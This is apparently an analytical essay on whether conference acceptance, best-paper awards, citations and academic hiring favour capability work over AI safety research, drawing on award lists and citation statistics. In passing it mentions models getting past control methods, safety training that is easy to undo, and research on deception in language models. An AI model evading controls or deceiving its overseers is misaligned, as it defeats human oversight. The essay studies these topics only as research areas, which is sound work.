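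Acceptance rates for individual topics don't settle the matter either. ICLR 2026 accepted 28.7% of 108 papers on reducing hallucination (models making things up), almost the same as the 28.5% that *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable* calculates for the whole conference. ICLR 2025 accepted 41.0% of 39 such papers, against 32.2% overall, but that difference amounts to only about three or four papers. Hallucination is also a borderline safety topic, and most of these papers would probably have fallen into the three-conference study's truthfulness class.

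A proper comparison would have to include withdrawn papers, which reviewers score even lower on average than rejected ones. For ICLR 2026, Paper Copilot, a website that tracks conference statistics, reports an average of 3.36 for withdrawn papers and 3.96 for rejected ones. The comparison would also have to look beyond review scores. Among ICLR 2026 papers with an average score near 5, acceptance rates typically differed by about 6 percentage points between two topics, so a bias could also enter when area chairs make their recommendations.

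Outsiders can't do the same for NeurIPS, because it publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree. The public sample for 2024 contained about 4,562 accepted papers and 268 rejected ones, although the conference rejected several times as many papers as it accepted.

### Explaining the growth

Relabelling could explain part of the increase, but superficial relabelling is unlikely to explain most of it. An author who would once have described a method as making models more reliable may now write "safety" in the abstract, and a language model that reads only abstracts would count the paper. Silva's second stage partly checks for this by dropping papers that mentioned safety only as a side note. If passing mentions were behind the growth, the gap between the stricter and looser series should have widened. Instead, the two rose together, with the stricter series about 1.5 to 2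 points lower. This check would still miss an author who rewrote the whole abstract around safety.

The evidence that fashionable topics have an advantage is harder to dismiss. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable* reports that ten fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 40.5% at ICLR 2025, compared with 27.5% for ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking. By 2026 the gap had narrowed, with rates of 32.5% and 24.6%. Authors therefore had some reason to move into new topics. But most of the ten growing topics were capability work, such as mathematical reasoning and using more computation on each answer, so the advantage of novelty isn't specific to safety. Causation could also run the other way, with topics growing because authors saw that papers on them were accepted.

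Safety funders probably helped to start the field, but they can't directly explain most of its recent growth if only 16% of the 2026 papers had a link to a tracked group. The list of tracked groups leaves out government grants and ordinary company research budgets, so funding in general could still be a cause. Another possible cause is that researchers responded to visible failures in widely used models, as the self-correction argument holds.

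Conferences are unlikely to penalise safety work heavily, because it grew from 9 papers to 999 and the area containing it had an average acceptance rate in 2024. They could still mildly prefer capabilities work. Safety remains a small part of the programme, and its second-largest subfield, alignment training, often makes models more useful to customers.

The subfields fit the measurability view better. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, while about 1% study people and 0.4% audit a system. Ethics papers use automated metrics less often (69%) and study people more often (11%). Their share of accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7%, while safety's share grew thirteenfold. Conceptual safety work barely grew. Silva's percentages imply about six agent foundations papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, while the total number of safety papers grew 38-fold.

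One conceptual question also did well once somebody found a way to score it. EigenBench, another ICLR 2026 oral in papers.cool's list, measures how closely a language model follows a given set of values. The paper says the field lacked quantitative measures of this, so its method has models judge one another's answers and turns the judgments into scores. One paper proves little, but the measurability view predicts this kind of success.

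Some of the smaller subfields fit that view poorly. Researchers can score control methods by how often a model gets past them, and dangerous-capability evaluations produce scores by definition, yet the three-conference count includes only 9 papers on control and 55 on these evaluations. Interpretability is the largest subfield, even though researchers often disagree about what a good explanation of a network would be. It does have the advantage that anyone can study a small open model on a few chips.

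Companies may explain some of these exceptions. The most worrying capabilities appear first in models that outsiders can't fully inspect, and companies can publish their tests as reports without going through a conference. Companies also built the chatbots that made red-teaming and safeguards popular subjects, which fits the jump in 2024. On the present evidence, company products best explain when the growth began, though which safety topics do well at conferences is best explained by how easily they can be measured.

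ICLR's rejected papers are public too, so someone could check whether the conference turns down many papers on agent foundations and AI welfare or hardly receives any.

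## Which papers win best-paper awards

In 2026, ICML gave awards to only 7 of its roughly 5,800 accepted main-track papers, and ICLR to 3 of 5,355. But far more people hear about a winner than about an ordinary poster, and a student choosing a topic may take the list of winners as a guide to what the field admires. If conferences prefer capability gains, that preference should show in the few papers their committees hold up as examples.

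### How committees choose

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, describe a process that began with reviewers' scores and area chairs' nominations. The program chairs picked 53 candidates from all eight of the conference's subject areas, to make up for differences in standards between areas. They then cut the list to 22, looking for a range of topics and for papers that deserved a strong accept, had "longevity potential" and would interest people outside a small subcommunity. A committee of 11 received anonymised copies, with two members assigned to each paper, and met to discuss them. The committee had no quota and could have honoured all 22, but it chose two outstanding papers and five honourable mentions.

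None of these criteria mentions benchmark scores. The preference for a range of topics should help safety papers reach the shortlist, but the preference for broad interest could hurt them if the chairs regard a small subject such as AI control as niche.

ICLR relied more on specialists, according to *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026). The conference started with 36 candidates. Area chairs had flagged 20 and 17 had very high review scores, with only one paper in both groups. Area chairs and reviewers may admire different work, but area chairs may also not bother to flag papers whose scores will already get them noticed.

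Each of the 12 committee members took three papers and consulted people who knew the subject, including the area chair and one to three researchers doing closely related work. A member could normally advance at most one paper, and seven advanced none. The committee then voted on the five papers that advanced, and the program chairs looked at the votes and honoured three of those papers.

A single committee member could therefore end a paper's chances. The requirement to consult experts partly protects a safety paper whose assigned member finds the subject far-fetched. It helps less when experts disagree about the paper, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that some of the best research is controversial among specialists. ICLR's committee also knew who had written each paper, which could favour famous laboratories. One member proposed hiding the names, but the committee thought this would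 be difficult once ICLR had announced the accepted papers.

### What the winners did

The three conferences honoured 28 main-track papers in 2025 and 2026, counting runners-up and honourable mentions. NeurIPS had not announced its 2026 awards by 5 December, the day before the conference opened.

The table sorts the papers by main result, using the first of four categories that fits. A paper addresses safety if its main aim is to understand or prevent harmful or deceptive behaviour. It exposes a failure if its main finding is that existing systems or methods fall short in a way people had overlooked. It raises performance if its main result is a better or more efficient method. The remaining papers explain or prove something. The lists of 2025 winners come from announcements by NeurIPS (2025) and ICLR (2025) and from AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025).

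| Paper | Award | Subject or main result |
|---|---|---|
| **Raises performance** | | |
| *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* | NeurIPS 2025, best | A small change to attention improves language models |
| *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* | NeurIPS 2025, best | Much deeper networks get better at reaching goals in simulations |
| *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* | ICML 2025, outstanding | Choosing what to fill in first helps a model solve puzzles |
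| *Score Matching with Missing Data* | ICML 2025, outstanding | A training method now works with incomplete data |
| *CollabLLM* | ICML 2025, outstanding | Training on whole conversations makes models more helpful |
| *AlphaEdit* | ICLR 2025, outstanding | Changing facts in a model does less damage to its other knowledge |
| *SAM 2* | ICLR 2025, mention | One model picks out objects in images and videos |
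| *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* | ICLR 2025, mention | Combining small and large models gives faster answers |
| *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* | ICML 2026, mention | Better choice of training clips improves motion in generated video |
| *The Polar Express* | ICLR 2026, mention | A calculation inside Muon runs faster |
| **Explains or proves something** | | |
| *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* | NeurIPS 2025, best | Why image generators learn general patterns before they copy |
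| *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* | NeurIPS 2025, runner-up | A 30-year-old question about unlabelled data |
| *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* | NeurIPS 2025, runner-up | Why larger language models do better |
| *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* | ICML 2025, outstanding | What guarantees about a model's errors really mean |
| *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* | ICML 2025, outstanding | When better prediction helps people in need more than extra staff would |
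| *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* | ICLR 2025, outstanding | How further training changes a model's answers |
| *Data Shapley in One Training Run* | ICLR 2025, mention | How much each training example contributes |
| *High-Accuracy Sampling for Diffusion Models and Log-Concave Distributions* | ICML 2026, outstanding | How few steps accurate sampling needs |
| *How much can language models memorize?* | ICML 2026, mention | About 3.6 bits per parameter |
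| *A Random Matrix Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* | ICML 2026, mention | Why separately trained generators produce similar images |
| *To Grok Grokking* | ICML 2026, mention | Why a simple model can fit its data long before it generalises |
| *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* | ICLR 2026, outstanding | How compactly transformers can describe a language |
| **Exposes a failure** | | |
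| *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* | NeurIPS 2025, runner-up | A popular training method adds no new reasoning ability |
| *Roll the dice & look before you leap* | ICML 2025, outstanding | Learning to predict the next word limits creativity |
| *The Flexibility Trap* | ICML 2026, outstanding | Models free to write in any order avoid the hardest choices |
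| *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* | ICLR 2026, outstanding | Models become unreliable when users explain a task gradually |
| **Addresses safety** | | |
| *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* | ICLR 2025, outstanding | Why safety training is easy to undo |
| *The Obfuscation Atlas* | ICML 2026, mention | Honesty in language models |

Twelve papers explain or prove something, ten raise performance, four expose a failure and two address safety. Of the 16 that won a top award, six raise performance. The share of all accepted papers whose main result is a better method is unknown but probably well over a third. If so, award committees favour capability work less than the conferences as a whole do.

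Kamath and colleagues admit that the gains from *The Polar Express* were "at times modest", but say the award committee appreciated its principled approach. NeurIPS called the paper on reinforcement learning and reasoning a "critically important negative finding". These comments conflict with the complaint that the field honours only record scores, although award committees spend far more time on each paper than ordinary reviewers do, so their judgments may not reflect ordinary review.

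The sorting probably understates how much the winners help capability research. Developers can use all four papers on failures to improve their products, and counting those as capability work would bring the total to 14 of 28. *The Flexibility Trap* proposes a better way to train the models it criticises. Theory can also make systems more efficient. *High-Accuracy Sampling* reduces the number of steps a program needs to generate a sample with error ε. That number grew as a power of 1/ε in earlier methods, but grows as a power of log(1/ε) in the new one. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies 1/ε by 100 but only doubles log(1/ε).

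Some evidence supports the view that companies set the direction of research. *Gated Attention* compared more than 30 variants of large models, which the NeurIPS committee said was possible only with industrial-scale computing. Alibaba was already using the method in its Qwen3-Next models. The committee commended the authors for sharing their results as openness about language models was declining. Five of the committee's 14 members listed a company affiliation, though there is no sign that this affected their choice.

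### Awards for safety research

*Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) was one of three outstanding papers at ICLR 2025, after NeurIPS had rejected it the year before. The award is the clearest evidence that conferences value safety. The paper traces several weaknesses of safety training to a common cause, that the training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answer.

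*The Obfuscation Atlas*, which received an honourable mention at ICML 2026, studies how training affects whether a language model is honest. The ICML committee found the paper's talk of deception and honesty somewhat anthropomorphic but judged the problem important and the results highly useful for alignment. The committee evidently did not require safety papers to use terms that every member liked.

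Safety papers won two of the 28 awards, which is also about what one would expect if committees ignored topic. In the three-conference count, safety papers made up 6.1% of accepted papers in 2025 and 8.3% at ICLR and ICML in 2026. Applying those shares to the 18 awards in 2025 and the 10 in 2026 gives an expected 1.9 awards for safety papers.

But that match is mostly luck, because the numbers are so small. If committees were only half as likely to choose a safety paper as any other accepted paper, they would still honour at least two safety papers about a quarter of the time. If they were twice as likely, they would honour two or fewer about as often. The awards are therefore consistent with a substantial bias in either direction. The decisions also aren't fully independent, because some people served on several committees. Luke Zettlemoyer, for example, sat on the committees for ICLR 2025,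 NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026.

A broader definition of safety would raise the count. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* builds on a small model that Anthropic devised for interpretability research, and *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* is about knowing how a system will perform in high-stakes use. Roytburg and Miller include work on uncertainty in safety, so they might well count the second. Counting either paper would raise the total by half.

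The main-track list also leaves out the fourth NeurIPS 2025 best paper, *Artificial Hivemind*, which NeurIPS's official list places in the datasets and benchmarks track. *Artificial Hivemind* found that different language models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and describes this as a long-term safety risk. The committee praised it for addressing social problems instead of only improving technical performance.

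ICML gives separate awards to position papers, and some of these are unflattering to safety research. The 2026 award went to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, which argues that authorities can misuse the methods for giving AI systems acceptable values. The honourable mention went to a paper arguing that deepfake research neglects the victims of sexual images made without consent. One of the two 2025 winners criticised AI safety for paying too little attention to the future of work. (The other was about peer review.)

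These choices show that ICML's position-paper chairs take the social effects of AI seriously, which is evidence against a simple preference for capabilities. But an alignment researcher might reasonably feel that critics of alignment research had a better chance of this prize than people trying to advance it. A prize for criticism could still improve safety research if it leads researchers to choose better problems.

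### Test-of-time awards

Awards for papers from ten years earlier look very different. Kilian Weinberger ran ICML's 2026 process, which started with every paper from the 2016 conference and narrowed them to eight based on citations and scholarly reputation. He then consulted leading researchers in each subfield. The winner was *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a method for training many copies of a learning agent in parallel. Agarwal and colleagues say asynchronous reinforcement learning later played a major part in training language models.

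The other recent winners are also methods:

- NeurIPS (2025) honoured Faster R-CNN, a fast way to detect objects in pictures, and pointed out that it had more than 56,700 citations.
- ICML 2025 honoured batch normalisation, which let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. It also gave honourable mentions to a reinforcement learning algorithm and a method for approximating probability distributions.
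- ICLR (2025) honoured Adam, an algorithm widely used to train neural networks, with the 2014 attention paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio as runner-up.
- ICLR 2026 honoured an image generator and a reinforcement learning method for continuous movements, as listed in BestHub's *ICLR 2026 Award Winners* (2026).

All nine papers helped people build more capable systems, and none is mainly about safety. This is weak evidence of bias, because the conferences of 2014 to 2016 published almost no safety research by today's definitions. Even if 0.3% of papers had been about safety, as in 2019, nine papers chosen at random would include a safety paper only about 3% of the time. The 2024 conferences, the first with several hundred safety papers, won't be eligible until 2034.

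The awards can still affect current researchers. They recognise a decade of capability methods as the field's lasting achievements, and a shortlist based on citations favours methods that thousands of later authors use.

### Whether prizes change what others study

The best evidence on this question comes from science in general. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021, *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*) studied 405 prizes that scientists won about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines.

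Committees may simply give prizes to people in growing fields, so Jin and colleagues matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that hadn't won. The matched topics had grown at a statistically indistinguishable rate on six measures in each of the ten years before the prize. The researchers then compared the two groups afterwards, using

Δ_t = log(Y_t) − log(Ỹ_t),

where Y_t is the prizewinning topic's level on some measure t years after the prize and Ỹ_t is the average for its matches. For the number of papers, Δ was 0.335 after ten years. Since e^0.335 is about 1.40, prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than their matches.

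| Measure, ten years after the prize | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | 40% |
| Citations per year | 33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% |
| Scientists continuing to work on the topic | 55% |
| Scientists new to the topic | 37% |
| Highly cited scientists from across the discipline | 47% |

The gap opened in the year after the prize. It was larger when the prize was for recent work and, to a lesser extent, when the prize was specific to one discipline. Prize money made less difference. Extra research funding doesn't seem to explain the growth, because grants from the US National Institutes of Health stayed roughly level in the 2,853 topics that Jin and colleagues could check. Still, about 40% of prizewinning topics didn't outgrow their matches.

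Jin and colleagues describe their results as non-causal. A committee might recognize that a topic is about to become important before its publication record shows it, in which case the topic would have grown without the prize. Matching topics on past growth can't rule this out, however close the match.

Conference awards belong to one field and recognise new work, the two features associated with the most growth in the study. But the study's prizes went to scientists with a body of work on a topic, while a best-paper award goes to one paper that may have no established topic around it. A paper about an obscure failure could win without giving newcomers an obvious next step.

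Machine learning also grows so fast that an effect of this size would be hard to see. A 40% lead after ten years is about 3.4% of extra growth a year, whereas ICLR submissions have grown about 50% a year on average since 2017. Awards might speed up the growth of a small topic, but they can't account for much of the rise in safety research.

Studies of best-paper awards have looked at citations instead of topics. Wainer, Eckmann and Rocha (2015), in *Peer-Selected "Best Papers"*, found that a winner at a computer science conference had a 72% to 78% chance, depending on the database, of having more citations than a random paper from the same conference. The advantage didn't change significantly with the age of the award, though it might have grown if publicity kept building up. Community Data Science's *Awards and citations at computing conferences* describes a study by Lee of 43,000 papers,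 in which winners had many more citations even after adjusting for other differences. Probably committees recognise papers that people will want to build on, and the award also draws attention to them.

ICML's shortlist offers a better way to separate these explanations. In 2026, 15 papers reached the last round without winning an award. They had passed the same tests as the seven winners, so comparing what happens to the two groups' topics would come closer to measuring the award's effect. One year is far too little data, but ICML could release its shortlists after a few years so that researchers could combine them.

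If prizes do make topics grow, a prize for safety research would be a cheap way to attract people to it. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the prize should go to recent work and that the amount of money matters less. If a neglected safety topic would otherwise reach 50 papers a year in a decade, a prize with the average effect would bring it to 70. The researchers it attracted wouldn't necessarily all come from other work, because 46% of those who entered prizewinning topics were publishing for the first time.

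## Whether citations and hiring criteria favour capability work

Hiring committees can look at a researcher's publications and citation count, and ICML chose its test-of-time finalists partly by citations. If either measure favours capability work, it will influence far more careers than best-paper awards do, because very few researchers win prizes, while all have publications and most have a citation count.

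### What highly cited papers value

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) analyses the 100 most-cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line, more than 3,500 sentences in all. They recorded a value whenever a sentence presented some property of the research as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, added other values as they found them, and had 59 after merging near-synonyms.

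| Value | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

None of the 100 papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Birhane and colleagues also graded how each paper justified its choice of project. 68% mentioned no need in society, and 17% named one without explaining how the project related to it. Another 11% partly justified the connection and 4% did so rigorously, which together give the study's headline figure of 15%. One paper discussed possible harm from its work and one more mentioned it. The other 98 did neither, although some of them were about face-swapping or identifying people in images.

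These results fit the view that the field rewards capability gains, but they fit the measurability view about as well. One of the study's random examples of a sentence that values performance reports "high robust accuracy", which means accuracy under deliberate attack. Many counts of safety research include such work. A safety paper with a record score would therefore have counted toward the 96%, just as a paper on a faster training method would.

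The study also can't show that valuing performance attracts citations, because it has no comparison group of less-cited papers. If 96% of those papers valued performance too, valuing it wouldn't explain why some papers are cited more than others. Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because they thought these best reflect and shape the field's values, and they don't claim that the percentages hold for all papers.

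The readers' labels are more reliable for the overall ranking of values than for any single paper. Pairs of readers agreed 87% of the time when labelling sentences, but their agreement on the values in each paper, corrected for chance, was only 0.45. For the two questions about society, it was 0.60 and 0.79. Their rankings of the values by frequency matched well, with a score of 0.80.

Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers define these values in ways that concentrate power. Their best example is efficiency. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued needing few resources, and many presented it as a way to train larger models. None offered evidence that it helped people with little computing power. It can still help them, since a student with one chip can also use a faster algorithm.

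The ties between these papers and companies grew quickly over the decade.

| Share of highly cited papers with | 2008 and 2009 | 2018 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| An author at a company | 24% | 55% |
| An author at a big technology company | 13% | 47% |
| Any company tie, including funding | 45% | 79% |
| Any tie to a big technology company | 21% | 66% |

Birhane and colleagues cite Ahmed and Wahed's count that 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers had a company author in 2019. Compared with these shares, company papers were overrepresented among the most cited. Their authors may have chosen more useful problems, but they also had more chips and better-known employers, and Birhane and colleagues' study doesn't separate these causes.

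The newest papers in the sample came out before NeurIPS introduced impact statements in 2020 and before ChatGPT, so the 1% that discussed harm is weak evidence about current papers. The closest thing to a replication is *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, by Jiang, August and colleagues (2025). They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, built word lists to identify each value, and ran the lists on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision and other AI abstracts emphasised performance, generality and novelty, which is broadly consistent with the earlier study. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the period, so authors seem to have become more explicit about the merits of their work in general.

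Birhane and colleagues would probably not accept this as confirmation, because when they tried keyword searches on their own sample, the searches missed subtly expressed values and exaggerated obvious ones. Jiang and colleagues also leave the relation between values and citations to future work, so they don't show whether papers that emphasise performance are cited more.

### Citations of safety papers

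A more direct approach is to count citations of safety papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a trained classifier to identify safety articles in a large collection of research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of AI research. These averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported averages of 33 and 16.

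ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extended the data to 2024. The table compares ETO's figures for safety with those for AI as a whole in selected countries and organisations.

| Authors from | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 32.3 | 27.1 |
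| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| India | 2,327 | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 | 52.4 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 35.1 |
| Google | 363 | 199.5 | 168.5 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 104.7 |
| Amazon | 194 | 59.0 | 44.7 |
| Meta | 124 | 70.5 | 112.2 |
| Nvidia | 83 | 61.2 | 102.7 |

Safety articles had the higher average in all nine countries on both of ETO's main lists. Among the nine companies on both lists, they had the higher average at four and the lower at five.

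A few highly cited papers can raise an average far above what a typical paper receives. ETO gives separate figures for the most-cited tenth of articles, so their effect can be removed. Without them, American safety articles still average about 18 citations, compared with about 11 for American AI articles. In China, the averages are about 14 and 9. Safety articles' lead in citations therefore doesn't come only from a few highly cited papers.

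ETO's definition is a bigger problem for readers interested in AI safety in the narrower sense. According to ETO's description of its method, safety research includes robustness, explainability, biased data, and testing systems in use. Articles that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to count, and research agendas ordinarily don't count at all. We can therefore learn little from the average about the conceptual safety work that reviewers find hardest to judge. Articles that rely heavily on benchmark gains are also less likely to count, so some safety papers with record scores may be counted only in the AI total.

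The AI total also does not measure capability work at conferences. About a tenth of its articles have an application in medicine, and it includes 1,834 articles from the State Grid Corporation of China, which average 10.4 citations each. Safety papers may be cited more than this mixture but less than papers on new methods for training language models.

The company figures are closer to the right comparison, because safety and capability researchers at the same company share its name and often its computing power. At Meta and Nvidia, safety articles had roughly 60% as many citations as the company's AI articles in general. But the numbers are so small that one safety paper with about 5,200 extra citations would have closed Meta's gap, and a successful open model can easily get more than that.

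Author prestige probably explains some of safety articles' citation lead in the worldwide figures. American authors contributed to 21% of safety articles but 14% of AI articles, and American articles have more citations than average in both groups. Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley are among the largest producers of safety articles, but none is among the ten largest producers of AI articles. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018), a study of hiring among computer science departments, suggests that ideas from well-regarded universities spread further for reasons other than quality. Comparing articles from the same country removes part of this effect, and the lead shrinks from 75% worldwide to 11% in Britain and 42% in the United States. Some of this difference may arise because the worldwide figures cover slightly different years.

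A field's growth also affects its citation rate, because citations come from the reference lists of other papers. Suppose a field published 100 papers last year and 150 this year, and each new paper cites ten of last year's. Last year's papers then receive 15 citations each on average, whereas they would receive 10 if the field had stayed at 100 papers. ETO found that safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023, which should have raised its citation rate. However, rapid growth also means that many safety articles are recent and have had little time to collect citations, so the net effect could have been to raise or lower the rate.

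On this evidence, researchers who enter safety in the broad sense don't have to accept fewer citations. We don't know whether that is also true of small subjects such as AI control, and it may not be, because a paper on a subject with ten active researchers has few people to cite it. Someone could settle much of this with existing data by taking ICLR papers from the same year with similar review scores and checking whether the ones the three-conference study labelled as safety were later cited less than the others.

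### A review system trained to predict citations

Conferences decide on papers before anyone knows how many citations they will get. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' scores were almost useless for predicting the citations of accepted papers. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict citations more accurately. If conferences relied on such a system, citations would affect acceptance as well as careers.

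They began with a small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and trained it to imitate human reviews from a collection of 20,861 AI papers. They then had it rate papers from 1 to 10 and rewarded it for ratings that matched later citations. If a paper has c citations, its target rating is

ĉ = min(10, c/5),

so every paper with 50 or more citations should get a 10. For a rating r, the reward is

10 − 1.8 × |r − ĉ|, plus 4 if c is above 150 and r is at least 7.

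Rasool and colleagues keep the reward between 1 and 14. A paper on a neglected safety problem that ends up with 10 citations has a target rating of 2, and the model gets the full 10 points for giving it that rating. If the model rates it 8, the formula gives −0.8, which is raised to the minimum of 1. For a paper on a training method with 200 citations, a rating of 8 gets 10.4. Because the reward is based on citations, the model cannot learn from it that the safety paper was important to the few people who needed it.

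The counts cover only the two years after publication, although Rasool and colleagues describe their target as long-term impact. A system trained this way might well have given a low rating to the LSTM paper, which gathered citations slowly for years. A paper on a danger that doesn't yet exist is likely to have the same problem.

Rasool and colleagues tested the system on the 1,000 most-cited papers in their data that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. The system's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers. The system rated 10.2% of the high-impact papers at 7 or above, compared with 1.8% for human reviewers.

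The second comparison is unfair to the human reviewers, because the sample contains only papers that they had rejected, mostly with low scores. The system also gave higher ratings in general, averaging 6.08 against the reviewers' 5.11. In the first comparison, human scores averaged 5.32 for the most-cited tenth of papers and 5.06 for the least-cited tenth, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation as high as 0.492. Among the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers, the correlations were lower for both, at 0.427 for the system and 0.18 for humans. The system probably predicts citations better than reviewers do, but how much better is less clear.

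Rasool and colleagues present their system as an extra signal for editors, not a replacement for human judgment. Used that way, it could lead them to accept an unusual paper that reviewers had underrated. But area chairs with a dozen papers to decide on might start relying on the predicted rating alone. Authors would then have a reason to choose subjects that already attract many citations, and later versions of the system would be trained on the resulting citations.

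### Do employers count conference papers?

Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016) studied academic hiring in computer science in detail in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, using data on 2,659 professors hired by 205 North American computer science departments between 1970 and 2011. They modelled each year's hiring as a matching of candidates to openings, then added features to the model one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved its predictions of where candidates were hired.

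The most important factor in hiring was the difference in prestige between the university that trained a candidate and the one that hired them. The second was how many papers the candidate had published relative to the norm in their subfield. Postdoctoral experience and geography added little. Publications therefore seem to matter a good deal, though less than where someone studied.

The study has some limits. It includes only people who got jobs, so it shows what helps candidates reach a better department, not what gets them hired at all. It also counts journal and workshop papers along with those at the leading conferences.

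More recently, *ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025) examined the records of 57 doctoral graduates and postdocs who gave job talks at a leading computer science department in 2024 and 2025. Luo measures publications in "ICLR points", where one point is the average effort behind a paper at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. The candidates averaged about 7.5 points from first-author papers. That is a lot for someone who has just finished a doctorate, but these candidates had already won an interview, and nobody reported the records of those who hadn't.

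The points come from dividing the number of professors in each area by the number of papers they publish at its top conferences. A paper at a top computer security conference is worth 3.15 points, and a machine learning paper is worth 1. The method assumes that professors in every area put in equal effort and aim mostly at those conferences, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows how simply counting papers could hurt some safety researchers. A committee that did so would prefer someone with eight machine learning papers, worth 8 points, to someone with four papers at security conferences on attacking and defending models, worth 12.6.

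Rankings give whole departments a reason to count. CSRankings' *Computer Science Rankings*, a widely used website, ranks departments by their professors' papers at selected conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each paper is worth one point, divided equally among its authors. The site combines a department's totals c₁ to cₙ in n areas with a geometric mean:

((c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (cₙ + 1))^(1/n).

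If there were only two areas, a department with 10 points in each would score 11, while one with 50 in the first and none in the second would score about 7.1. The formula therefore favours departments that publish in many areas. Machine learning is one area and safety isn't listed as an area, so a department gets no extra credit for adding safety to its machine learning research, though it loses none as long as the safety papers appear at the listed conferences.

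A safety researcher who writes mainly online essays would contribute nothing to CSRankings. The ranking also leaves out some respected conferences, including COLT, a learning theory conference where one of Luo's 57 candidates had several papers.

CSRankings' *Frequently asked questions* calls its method bean-counting, but says the intent is to "count the right beans". The site avoids citation counts because people can manipulate them, for instance by agreeing to cite one another. It is mainly for prospective graduate students, and its rankings don't prove that hiring committees use the same list. But there are signs that universities pay attention. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* puts an asterisk next to the conferences CSRankings counts, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign publicised being among the five institutions with the most papers at NeurIPS 2025.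 Outside universities, MacroPolo's *AI Research Talent Data* identifies the world's top AI researchers mainly by publication at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

The pressure may begin before the doctorate. In a 2018 guide to applying for doctoral programmes, Dettmers assumed that readers aiming for top programmes probably had at least one publication already. That was one researcher's impression, and eight years later it is at best a rough indication of what admissions committees expect.

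*Position*, a 2025 critique of large AI conferences, calculates that AI professors now publish more than 4.5 papers a year each, about twice as many as a decade earlier and more than twice as many as computer scientists in other areas. One possible cause is that employers count papers when hiring. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026) describes how this might work in software engineering, where applicants who think employers rank them by number of papers submit more, and the others have to keep up. But more students per professor, larger author teams and better software would also raise the figure.

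### Do employers prefer capability papers?

Evidence that employers prefer one kind of paper to another is much harder to find. Way and colleagues inferred each professor's research topics from the words in their paper titles, but used the topics only to adjust for some subfields publishing more. They didn't test whether departments favoured candidates in certain subjects, and few of the people they studied could have worked on AI safety before 2011.

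Universities advertise for broad subjects, so an expert on deceptive models and an expert on faster training could both apply for most jobs in AI. Wills (2024), in *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, counted 865 advertised tenure-track positions at 423 American institutions for 2024. Academic Jobs' *Computer Science Jobs in Academia*, a less reliable source, gives 588 positions at 311 institutions for 2026, half of them in subjects such as AI and security.

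Two current advertisements are similarly broad. Texas Christian University, hiring for autumn 2026, asks for candidates who can lead "impactful scholarship", win outside funding and mentor students, and lists AI and cybersecurity among its areas of interest. For its 2026–27 season, the University of Texas at Austin encourages applications from anyone committed to research and teaching who has "the ambition to change the world". Terms like these don't favour capabilities or safety, and they let a committee count papers, read them closely or rely on recommendations. Two advertisements from one state can't support a general claim, and company posts could be quite different.

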